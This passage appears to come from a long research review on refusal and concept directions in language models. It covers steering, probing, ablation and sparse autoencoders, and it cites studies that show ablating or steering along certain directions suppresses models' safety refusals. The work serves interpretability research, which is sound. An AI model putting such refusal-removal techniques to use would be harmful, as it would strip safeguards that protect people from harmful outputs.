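According to Liu's summary of AxBench, the steering benchmark mentioned earlier, the mean difference was the best detector of concepts in Gemma-2, and prompting again beat every method that edited activations. The detection result seems to contradict Sadeghi and Becker, who found the mean difference a poor detector. But AxBench uses the highest score over all tokens in a text, while Sadeghi and Becker use the score at the last token. When they applied AxBench's rule to their own directions, AUROC fell by between 0.04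 and 0.10.

### Strong effects in the wrong direction

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) found that the directions to which the output is most sensitive can be the wrong ones to push along, so choosing a direction by sensitivity instead of with a probe can also fail.

Azizi and colleagues measured how well a steering vector v works by the loss L(v), the negative log-probability of a first word that signals the intended behaviour. They then estimated the *Hessian* H, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v. For a unit vector u, the curvature uᵀHu measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes along u. They call directions with very high curvature *sharp*, and small movements along them can have large effects that vary from prompt to prompt.

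A small component of a vector can account for most of the curvature along it. Suppose H = diag(100, 1) and v = (0.2, 0.98). The first coordinate accounts for 4% of v's squared length but contributes 4 of the total curvature of about 5. In the real models, the 15 sharpest directions accounted for 1% to 5% of the mean difference's squared length, compared with about 0.4% for a random vector.

The team steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using only the sharp part of the mean difference, on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers each. In all 36 conditions, most prompts moved away from the intended behaviour (53% to 100% overall, and 61% to 100% for refusal). Removing the sharp part rotated the mean difference by at most about 13 degrees, yet it improved longer generated texts in all 25 conditions tested.

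The reversals are less clear-cut than the count of 36 suggests, because on three of the four tasks the whole mean difference also pushed the wrong way at most layers. The sharp part therefore wasn't always spoiling an otherwise good vector. The improvement in longer texts is better evidence that the mean difference isn't the best direction for steering. It also supports Sadeghi and Becker's decision to hold the side effect constant, because a direction that strongly disturbs the model's predictions on neutral text would reach the limit on K at a low strength.

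### Would other settings have worked?

An intervention may fail just because the researcher steered too strongly, too weakly or in the wrong place. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show how much this can matter. They steered models of various sizes towards concepts such as Paris. A concept passed their test if its direction made related words more likely than words related to a control concept, the control's direction did the reverse, and random directions did neither.

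The effect rose with steering strength, peaked, and then fell as steering began to damage the output. It also varied sharply between layers. At a hand-picked layer and strength, the pass rate in five Qwen3 models ranged from 25% to 88%. When Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength using other concepts, it ranged from 71% to 100%. The two sets of results also differ in other ways, but someone who tried only the hand-picked settings could have concluded that most concepts in some of these models can't be steered.

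This is a serious objection to Jayabahu's null result, especially since a larger push worked in Qwen. It also applies to Tiwari and colleagues, because they worked at only one layer of one model. It is weaker against Liu and against Nwadike and colleagues, who varied the settings widely, although no search can cover every combination.

The objection is weakest against Sadeghi and Becker. They claim that one direction works better than another under the same conditions, and they checked this at ten depths, at several levels of side effect and with matched texts. It also held when they rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, in the four cases where they could make the comparison. But they always probed and steered at the same layer, so a probe from one layer might still steer well at another.

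### The missing test for refusal

Sadeghi and Becker didn't run their sweep on refusals of harmful requests, and they report that none of the earlier comparisons they cite varied the direction this way. So it hasn't been established where the best directions for probing and steering refusal lie between the discriminant and the mean difference.

Their closest experiment concerns questions a model can't answer. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions, allowed it to reply "I don't know", and computed a direction from two groups of questions, those it answered correctly at least once in six attempts and those it never did. The model had declined to answer most of the second group, so the direction is largely about declining. The table gives the rise in "I don't know" replies, in percentage points, on questions where the model had previously given wrong and inconsistent answers.

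| Model | Mean difference | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen | 30 | 28 |
| Gemma | 18 | 18 |

In this experiment, the best probe steered two of the three models nearly as well as the mean difference did. The experiment covers only two points on the range and one layer per model. It also concerns refusals for lack of knowledge, and Son and colleagues found that the direction for these overlaps only partly with the one for safety refusals.

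If refusal behaves like truthfulness, a covariance-corrected direction will detect it better, and a direction close to the mean difference will steer it better. If it behaves like sentiment did with the original texts, an intermediate direction may steer best. A sweep for refusal would also need to include ablation, since the best direction to ablate may differ from the best one to add. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test ablation, and much of the case for a single refusal direction depends on it.

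## Whether distant directions with the same effect share one mechanism

Two refusal directions can lie 50° or even 80° apart and still make a model refuse about equally often. In several of the experiments below, the difference between them affects the output, for example by changing the reasons the model gives for refusing. The null-space argument assumes the difference has no effect, so it doesn't explain why these directions produce similar refusal rates.

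### What the possible explanations predict

Distant directions may have the same effect because they share a component that produces it. Suppose a model refuses according to how far an activation lies along a unit vector u, and a direction w has a cosine of 0.5 with u. A push of size a along w moves the activation a/2 along u and 0.87a perpendicular to it. If only the movement along u matters, a push of 2a along w has the same effect on refusal as a push of a along u. A second direction could also have a cosine of 0.5 with u. If it had nothing else in common with w, the cosine between the two would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, an angle of about 76°, but they would induce refusal equally well.

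Unlike steering, ablation has no adjustable strength. If a harmful request's activation has a component s along u, ablating w still leaves 0.75s, which may be enough for the model to refuse. So if distant directions share a component, they should steer the model similarly once their strengths are adjusted, but ablating any one of them may have little effect.

Alternatively, the directions may act on separate mechanisms that both cause refusal. One might respond to harm and the other to missing information. Disabling one mechanism should then leave the refusals caused by the other intact, and each direction should keep its effect after the part it shares with the other direction is removed.

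Another possibility is that the directions only trigger the opening words of a refusal. A language model generates each token based on the text so far, so an answer that begins "I cannot" will probably continue as a refusal. If the directions do only this, starting the answer with those words should work as well as steering.

These explanations can overlap, since a shared component might work precisely by producing the opening words.

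### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 kinds of request that a model shouldn't simply answer. Seven concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. The other four treat the model as a person, ask for something it can't do, leave out necessary information, or have no definite answer. For each kind, they computed a mean difference from 32 such requests and 32 harmless ones.

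In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, with the highest between hate speech and crime. Sampling error explains little of the distance, because directions from separate samples of the same kind had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. But ten of the 11 directions were computed with the same pool of harmless prompts, so anything peculiar to those prompts appears in all ten and makes them look more alike.

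The team then steered three models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts in each group, whichever direction the team used. This agreement is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because any two interventions that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike.

The lower strengths are more informative. The table compares the hate-speech direction at 30% of the maximum strength with the four directions unrelated to safety at 60%. The harmless prompts are more useful for this comparison because Gemma already refused 89% to 97% of the harmful ones at a tenth of the maximum strength.

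| Direction | Cosine with the hate-speech direction | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 30% | 98% | 65% |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.42 | 60% | 100% | 66% |
| Unsupported requests | 0.50 | 60% | 95% | 69% |
| No determinate answer | 0.56 | 60% | 98% | 71% |
| Missing information | 0.42 | 60% | 94% | 47% |

Three of the four directions have the same effect as the hate-speech direction when applied at twice its strength, as expected if they share a component and their cosines are about 0.5. The direction for missing information doesn't fit this pattern. The hate-speech direction also can't be the shared component, because then no other direction should have a stronger effect at equal strength. The direction for unqualified professional advice did have a stronger effect at the 30% setting, where the model refused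 82% of harmless prompts.

Adding any one of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse almost everything, but ablating any one of them stopped at most 14% of refusals on a common set of prompts that Gemma normally refuses. For ten of the directions, ablation stopped fewer than 5%. A shared component with a moderate cosine to each direction would produce this pattern, but so would several mechanisms that can each cause a refusal alone.

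Joad and colleagues also ablated a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds. They report in their summary that this stopped 70% to 87% of refusals in the three models, and they take this as evidence of a common core. In their detailed results, however, mixed directions stopped only 27% to 46% when averaged over five random samples of prompts, depending on the model and the sample size.

In another test, the team ablated a single direction for safety refusals. At most 15% of Gemma's refusals remained for each of the seven safety-related kinds, while 34% to 45% remained for each of the other four. The remaining refusals must rely on something besides that direction. But more than half of the non-safety refusals stopped, which we wouldn't expect if the mechanisms were fully separate. The team tested Llama and Qwen on prompts chosen because Gemma refused them, and didn't report how many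 of them each model refused before ablation, so the results for those two models don't settle the question.

### How much do the latents overlap?

Joad and colleagues looked for the common core with sparse autoencoders. For each kind of request, they ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. In the middle layer, 893 latents appeared in all 11 lists. The team concludes that refusals share a reusable set of latents, and that a smaller number of specific ones, including latents for writing harassment and for transcribing audio, account for differences in style and subject.

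The size of this core is doubtful because directions with a higher cosine don't always share more latents. In the middle layer, the two directions with a cosine of −0.06 share 849 of their 1,000 latents, while the directions for hate speech and for one of the general safety sets, with a cosine of 0.88, share only 771. This may be because these autoencoders activate only about a hundred latents per token, so many latents may never be active on a few dozen prompts. Those latents would tie at zero and could fill the lower part of every list in the same order.

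The highest-ranked latents give more convincing evidence of a shared mechanism. Steering with the average direction of only ten per kind induced refusals, while random latents had much weaker effects. Seven high-ranking latents also recurred across the datasets. A language model labelled one of them as a sign of harmful messages on one set of prompts and of unsupported media requests on another. Some sharing therefore seems likely if the latents are well defined, which is a separate question.

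### Changing the reason for a refusal

The directions differ most in the kind of refusal they produce. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma on harmful requests that it refuses even without steering. Every refusal cited the model's own limitations when they used the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, and harm or ethics when they used the main safety direction. When a model steered along the direction for unsupported requests was asked how to steal money from an old lady, it explained that it had no body. The effect was weaker in Llama, where the direction for treating the model as a person most often still produced a refusal on safety grounds.

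The team also checked whether the directions encode only the subject of the prompts. They rewrote requests to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject, then recomputed the direction. Rewriting safety requests as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewritings, three had small effects of the intended kind and two had none. Most of the evidence that the directions encode the reason for refusal rather than the subject therefore comes from one case.

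*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) held the decision to refuse roughly constant and measured the change in wording. Gemma-2-9B refuses harmful requests by talking about harm, and deflects questions about its hidden instructions by talking about being a language model. Khindkar and Povarova added the mean difference for harmful requests while the model responded to questions about its instructions. It still refused more than 80% of the time, but the frequency of terms from a list that includes "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave frequencies between 1.13 and 2.16. The list also contains phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals.

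The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. On harmful requests, adding the direction for questions about the model's instructions raised the rate of language-model phrases from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The component that influences wording therefore differs in strength between the two directions.

The pair also fitted linear classifiers for the two kinds of refusal and found them 75° apart. That angle is weak evidence about the mechanism, since each classifier was fitted on only 10 prompts per group. The classifier for harmful requests had a cosine of 0.68 with the mean difference from the same prompts, so changing the method alone rotates the direction a lot.

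Their ablations are better evidence of separate parts. Ablating latents associated with harmful requests cut the refusal rate for those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the instructions at 100%. Ablating the latents associated with questions about the instructions cut those refusals to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. But the model replaced many of the lost refusals with evasive answers and disclosed little more than before.

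Khindkar and Povarova considered whether these are two complete refusal circuits or two detectors that feed a shared one. They favour two circuits because the ablations take effect at different depths, but detectors could also operate at different depths. At the latest of the three layers they tested, ablating the harm-related latents weakened both kinds of refusal, as expected if the two routes met before the output. The confidence interval for this spillover, 0.05 to 1.35 on a compliance scale of 0 to 5, is too wide to decide the question.

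Son and colleagues concluded that a model determines its reason for refusing in its later layers. The wording experiments show that intervening in the middle layers can already influence which reason the model gives.

### Ambiguous, unanswerable and harmful questions

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for not answering a question: it is ambiguous, it concerns something fictional that the model can't know about, or it is harmful. They built matched pairs from templates. For example, asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out is ambiguous because several films have that title, but asking about the 2006 film is not. Directions from these pairs had larger steering effects than those from unmatched datasets.

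In Qwen3-4B, the directions that worked best for knowledge, harm and ambiguity came from slightly different layers and had cosines of only 0.09 to 0.19 with one another, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Steering along the knowledge or harm direction still changed how often the model declined the other two kinds of question. In one case, subtracting the harm direction made the model invent an actress for a film role it had said it didn't recognise. Steering along the ambiguity direction affected responses to questions beyond the model's knowledge but not to harmful ones.

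Itai and colleagues attribute these effects to a shared component, and the low cosines don't rule that out. Suppose the three directions share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular. The cosine between any two is then the product of their cosines with the axis:

knowledge · harm = 0.190

knowledge · ambiguity = 0.163

harm · ambiguity = 0.092

The solution is about 0.58 for knowledge, 0.33 for harm and 0.28 for ambiguity. The ambiguity direction would therefore have the weakest effect on the other kinds of refusal, as the team found. But the values for harm and ambiguity are too close for the axis alone to explain why only one of these directions affected both other kinds. Part of the asymmetry may arise because Qwen declined every harmful question before steering. Its activations may have been so far past the point where it refuses that a small push back would have changed nothing. Since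 three cosines can always determine three unknowns in this way, the calculation shows only that a shared axis is possible.

The cosine of 0.19 between knowledge and harm is also far below the 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues found between knowledge and safety refusals. The models and prompts differ, and the higher figures are upper limits, but the angle between two kinds of refusal evidently still depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

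### Refusals that begin with "As"

The best evidence for the opening-words explanation comes from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, in which Kazei studied refusals caused by lack of knowledge, not safety refusals. When Qwen3-1.7B couldn't answer a question correctly, it either made up an answer or declined, usually with a response that began "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei didn't test whether the direction for these refusals is the same as the one for refusing harmful requests.

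Kazei obtained one direction from a probe that distinguishes refusals from made-up answers, another from an SAE latent that was active on every refusal, and a third by searching for the vector that most increased the probability of typical refusal opening words. The angles between them ranged from 50° to 81°. Kazei pushed the activation along each direction once, just before the model began its answer. The table gives the share of 201 made-up answers whose first word became a typical refusal opening. The strength of the push is relative to the length of the activation.

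| Direction | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 22% | 35% | 45% | 92% |
| SAE latent | 40% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimised vector | 54% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The version of the probe in this test had a cosine of 0.25 with the latent's direction. If the probe worked only through its component along that direction, it should need four times the latent's strength for the same effect. It needed about three times as much, reaching 92% at a strength of 0.91, while the latent reached 91% at 0.30. Kazei suggests that the rest of the probe direction contributes a little by promoting other openings, such as "There". The shared component thus predicts the required strength fairly well here, and that component seems to produce the opening word.

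In a smaller test with 30 made-up answers, strong pushes produced refusal openings in nearly every case, but no more than 30% became actual refusals, and the rest continued into an answer. For example, the model had named the wrong director for a 2024 film, and after the push it began with "As of 2024" and named a different wrong director.

Kazei then forced the model to begin with "As" without changing its activations. The model refused in 11 of the 30 cases (37%), and in 27% when forced to begin with "No". The push therefore seems to do little beyond choosing the first word. But with so few questions, a rate of 30% has a confidence interval from about 15% to 49%, so the test could have missed a substantial additional effect.

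The result may not hold even for other models' refusals from lack of knowledge. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a steering vector several times as long as the activation turned 87% of the made-up answers into refusals. Either Gemma is more likely than Qwen to keep refusing once it has begun a refusal, or the vector also affects the text after the opening. Kazei reports the forced-opening control only for Qwen.

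Opening words may matter for safety refusals too. Kazei cites work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who found in 2025 that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. But the opening of a refusal can't explain everything that directions from harmful requests do. For example, Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction also changed models' judgements of whether a request could cause harm, in a test where neither possible answer would begin a refusal.

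### Why steering alone can't decide

*What Drives Representation Steering* (2026) reports that refusal vectors obtained by different methods act through functionally similar circuits, and that about 10% of the model's edges (the connections between components such as attention heads) are enough to reproduce the vectors' effect on whole answers. This is evidence against entirely separate mechanisms, but the model could still have separate detectors whose effects merge after the layer where the researcher steers. The finding also concerns how the model responds to steering, and ordinary refusals might use different connections.

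The fact that two directions both induce refusal doesn't show whether they act through a shared component or separate mechanisms. Consider two hypothetical models with two-coordinate activations. Model A refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 1, and model B refuses when either the first or the second coordinate exceeds 1. Starting from (0, 0), a push of strength 3 causes a refusal in A along either (0.5, 0.87) or (0.5, −0.87), and in B along either (1, 0) or (0, 1).

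The models respond differently if the researcher removes the shared component of each pair of directions, which lies along the pair's average. In A, this leaves (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87), which have no effect at any strength. In B, it leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and adding either at strength 3 still causes a refusal because it moves one coordinate to 1.5. The same test on a real model would be harder to interpret, since later layers could turn what remains back into the component the researcher removed.

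Khindkar and Povarova leave to future work a related test, steering with only the part of their harmful-request classifier that is perpendicular to the mean difference. In the closest existing evidence for safety refusals, Wollschläger and colleagues found representationally independent directions that could suppress refusal even though they were perpendicular to the mean difference. The mean difference is therefore unlikely to be a component that all refusal directions share, but they could still share another axis.

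To find out whether the direction does more than start a refusal, a researcher would have to fix the first few words of the answer and see whether the push still changed the rest.

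## What this means for claims of a single feature basis

Whether distant directions with the same effect are a problem for the idea that language models represent concepts linearly depends on the version of the idea, and people often run three versions together. The most modest is that concepts are *linearly readable*, meaning that some weighted sum of an activation's coordinates separates texts with the concept from texts without it. A stronger version gives each concept one direction. The strongest is that a model has a *single feature basis*, one correct list of feature directions, and that every activation is a sum of a few of them. ("Basis" is a loose word here, since the list could contain many more directions than the residual stream has dimensions.)

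Differences between extraction methods are little evidence against linear readability. If one linear score separates two groups of texts by a clear margin, slightly tilted versions of it will also separate them, so a readable concept normally has many good probes. Sadeghi and Becker's best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, although they pointed well away from the mean difference.

The claim that each concept has one direction is harder to defend. Noël's 36 framings of one concept gave directions with an average cosine of only 0.37, and the best direction for detecting a concept was usually not the best for steering. The claim could be revised to allow each concept one filter for detecting and one pattern for steering. That would still leave the differences between framings unexplained, unless someone can say which framing is right.

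If a model had a single feature basis, meaning a fixed list of features, each contrast set would yield a different mixture of them. This could explain why different framings give different refusal directions, and researchers could look for refusal in the list instead of computing it from prompts. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) treat mean differences as such mixtures in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. They paired activations from unsafe and safe answers, trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences, and report that the mean difference between the two groups contained components related to refusal. But this list of components also came from a contrast set, and language-model judges then filtered it. The list would have to be independent of such choices to support the idea of one direction per concept.

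### The training objective

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for finding such a list. An SAE's encoder turns an activation h into m latent values f₁, …, f_m, none of them negative and most of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m

where b is a fixed offset and dᵢ is the unit vector that belongs to latent i. In the original design, training lowers the average of

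‖h − ĥ‖² + c(f₁ + … + f_m)

over a large collection of activations. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most latents at zero, and c sets its weight. The newer TopK design drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latent values for each activation. Neither version takes any account of what the model does with the activation.

This can make an SAE misrepresent even a very simple model. Suppose a model shifts the activation by (1, 0) for every request it refuses, and by a further (0, 1) if the reason is harm. Refusals for harm are then at (1, 1) and all others at (1, 0). An SAE with latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) would match the model's two components, and its latent values for a refusal for harm would add up to 2. An SAE with latents along (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct both points equally well, but its values for a refusal for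 harm add up to only 1.41, so training favours it. One of its latents stands for refusal for harm and the other for refusal for any other reason, so neither stands for refusal in general.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a general rule behind such cases, which is that no latent in an optimal solution is active only when another one is. A harm latent that was active only when a general refusal latent was active would break this rule. The analysis covers the penalised objective with an ideal encoder, so real SAEs follow the rule only approximately. Even so, because of the rule, failing to find a general refusal latent is poor evidence that the model has no general refusal direction. The latents that Joad and colleagues found to be shared across kinds of refusal also may not be the model's own units.

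### Changing the number of latents

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They tested completeness with eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a latent improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, the smaller SAE had been missing something, and if it made them worse, it duplicated something already there.

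Latents tended to improve the smaller SAE when added to it if their cosine with every latent already there was below 0.7. When the second-smallest SAE was compared with the smallest, 657 of its 1,536 latents met this criterion. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE's squared error was 3.29 on text where that latent was active, compared with 2.70 elsewhere.

To test whether latents are atomic, the team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The second SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four "meta-latents". For example, the latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents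 of a much smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

The decompositions explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a latent like the one for Einstein contains much that the listed parts don't capture. The training objective itself encourages SAEs to combine features, so the combinations don't show that GPT-2 lacks atomic units. Leask and colleagues leave open whether such units exist and advise choosing the number of latents to suit the task.

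Making SAEs larger is unlikely to settle whether there is a single feature basis. Dorrell shows that as a dictionary widens, its categories keep getting finer until every set of activations that point the same way has its own latent. The list of features therefore depends on the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses.

### Changing the random seed

Even with a fixed number of latents, the list of features depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs using the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the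 same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the same feed-forward layer of the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more SAEs matched more latents, but slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had clear interpretations, so a single training run misses features that a researcher would want to know about.

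*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its SAE training on GPT-2 was robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies that found high overlap used smaller SAEs with a sparsity penalty. In their own tests, SAEs trained with the penalty also overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and overlap fell as the number of latents grew.

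A much larger experiment suggests that the unstable latents matter less than you would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only the decoder vectors, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and the like. Removing them hardly affected the reconstructions or GPT-2's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

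Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8%. The team also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, where the stable latents largely disappeared even though automated descriptions could still score well. Stability across seeds therefore reflects something GPT-2 learned, and testing for it reveals a failure that plausible descriptions would hide. However, GPT-2 has no safety training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether refusal latents would be stable.

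Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from one run spanned much the same region of activation space as those from another. They suggest that different SAEs represent a shared region with different axes. In a simulation with 32 dimensions, they created 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker, because the region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, and two random regions of that size would overlap a lot anyway.

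If refusal occupies a region of several dimensions, as Wollschläger and colleagues argue, SAEs might consistently find that region but divide it into different latents each time.

### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

Seed dependence isn't inevitable in principle. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) consider data in which every point is exactly a weighted sum of at most k of m fixed directions. They assume the *spark condition*, which says that two different such sums never give the same point. They prove that, with enough suitably varied points, any m directions that reproduce the data exactly, using at most k per point, must match the original directions except for order and scale.

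When k = 1, every point lies along one of the directions, so one point per direction reveals the whole list. For larger k, the proof uses points from every combination of k directions, and k + 1 random points from each combination are enough. With 16 directions taken three at a time, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 points are enough. With 16,384 latents taken 64 at a time, as in the GPT-2 SAEs above, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations, and no collection of text will come near supplying that many points. The proof shows only that these numbers are sufficient, not that they are necessary, and Hillar and Sommer expect that better proofs could lower them.

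Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this theorem to argue that researchers have given up on consistency too early. They point out that a TopK SAE fixes k by design and that training pushes it towards the theorem's conditions by reducing the reconstruction error. They measure consistency by matching the latents of two SAEs one to one and averaging the absolute cosines. In simulated data with 16 true directions, a TopK SAE with 16 latents matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an SAE with a sparsity penalty.

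On Pythia-160M, two TopK SAEs had a consistency score of about 0.80, ranging from 0.51 for the most rarely active latents to 0.96 for the most frequently active. Song and colleagues chose each design's settings by this score, so 0.80 is closer to the best attainable result than to a typical one. The studies also differ on which design is more consistent. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of latents were unstable in SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, though those SAEs explained only 83% to 86% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for their main TopK SAEs.

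The theorem requires exact reconstruction, but on real activations those TopK SAEs leave 11% of the variance unexplained. It also requires as many latents as true features, and nobody knows how many true features a language model has. In Song and colleagues' simulations, SAEs with twice as many latents as true features matched those features at 0.95 but agreed with one another at only 0.77. SAEs with a tenth as many latents agreed at 0.60.

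Two SAEs can also have identical directions but activate different latents on the same input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen for some dictionaries, even when the reconstructions are equally good. In practice, they found that for SAEs with 4,096 latents trained on Pythia-160M, the matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but the overlap between the sets of active latents was only 0.40 (the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one). With 40 latents active at a time in each SAE, that means about 23 in common.

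Nelson and colleagues then redesigned the SAE to come closer to the conditions for uniqueness. On simulated data, the overlap rose to 0.997 and the reconstruction error fell to 0.001. On Pythia, the same design had a lower error than the standard SAE (0.148 against 0.166) but a slightly lower overlap (0.375). Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. A simpler change, allowing latents to take negative values, raised the overlap on Pythia to 0.63, so Song and colleagues are right that consistency can improve.

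Even if SAEs consistently found the same features, those features wouldn't necessarily be the ones the model uses. The theorem concerns the uniqueness of a dataset's description, and a different dataset could have a different description. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfied the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data but increasingly failed them on data less similar to it. The directions that best describe activations also may not be the ones later layers respond to. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, for example, ablating the latents most aligned with a truth probe changed relatively few answers.

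### Carrying directions between models

If separately trained models used the same features, a direction from one should work in another after translation. Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They fitted linear maps between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts, without any concept labels, then used the maps to translate probes and mean differences, each by its own rule. Translating in both directions between each pair, for two concepts, gave 12 comparisons.

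In all 12 comparisons, the transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean difference had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference, a smaller share than the probe's in 11 comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker had decided beforehand to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. By that standard, the probe transferred strongly in every comparison. The mean difference transferred strongly in two and weakly in one, and the other nine were inconclusive.

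The advantage for probes comes partly from measuring them with AUROC, which changes little near its maximum. A probe can lose a third of the separation between two groups, measured in standard deviations, and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. When Sadeghi and Becker compared separations, transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the original separation and still did better than mean differences in nine of the 12 comparisons. The linear maps were also less accurate for the concept texts than for neutral ones, which may explain some of the loss in steering.

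The models seem fairly similar in how these concepts can be read, but less clearly similar in how they can be changed. Different directions can also steer successfully. The sentiment directions transferred to Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Gemma's mean difference is a poor sentiment probe (AUROC 0.63), so most of its length probably has little to do with sentiment.

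### What a claim about "the" direction must state

Other researchers can test a claim about a concept's direction only if they can compute the same vector and know what it should do. The claim must therefore state the contrast set, layer, token position and pooling, which determine the mean difference. It must also state the inner product, which determines whether and how to correct the mean difference for covariance, and which directions count as perpendicular to it. Finally, it must name an intervention and set a limit on the side effects, because a strong enough push in almost any direction changes what a model does.

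Arditi and colleagues' claim that a single direction mediates refusal does well by this standard:

| What to state | Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Contrast set | 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions |
| Layer | Selected for each model, from about a quarter to more than three quarters of the way through |
| Token position | Selected for each model from the tokens after the instruction; the last one in nine of 13 models |
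| Pooling | None, since each activation comes from one token |
| Inner product | The ordinary dot product, which the ablation formula assumes |
| Intervention | Adding the mean difference, and ablating its direction |
| Side effects | Little change on most knowledge and mathematics tests; a loss of 1.0 to 5.9 points on TruthfulQA |

With these details, the claim is that in each of the 13 models, at least one of the candidate mean differences from different layers and positions induces refusal when added and largely stops it when ablated, with little damage to other abilities. Anyone can test this on new requests or models, and it can fail, as it did when the original selection rule found no acceptable candidate in Gemma-2-27B. The contrast set also limits the claim to refusals of harmful requests, so it doesn't cover a model that declines because it doesn't know the answer.

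Calling the refusal direction "single" is a claim about all the directions that Arditi and colleagues didn't try, and nothing in the table supports it. To make the claim testable, they would have to say how different another direction must be, and how strong its effect must be, to count as a counterexample. They could predict, for example, that no direction with a cosine similarity below 0.5 to theirs suppresses refusal half as well with the same side effects. The perpendicular directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found would be the first to test.
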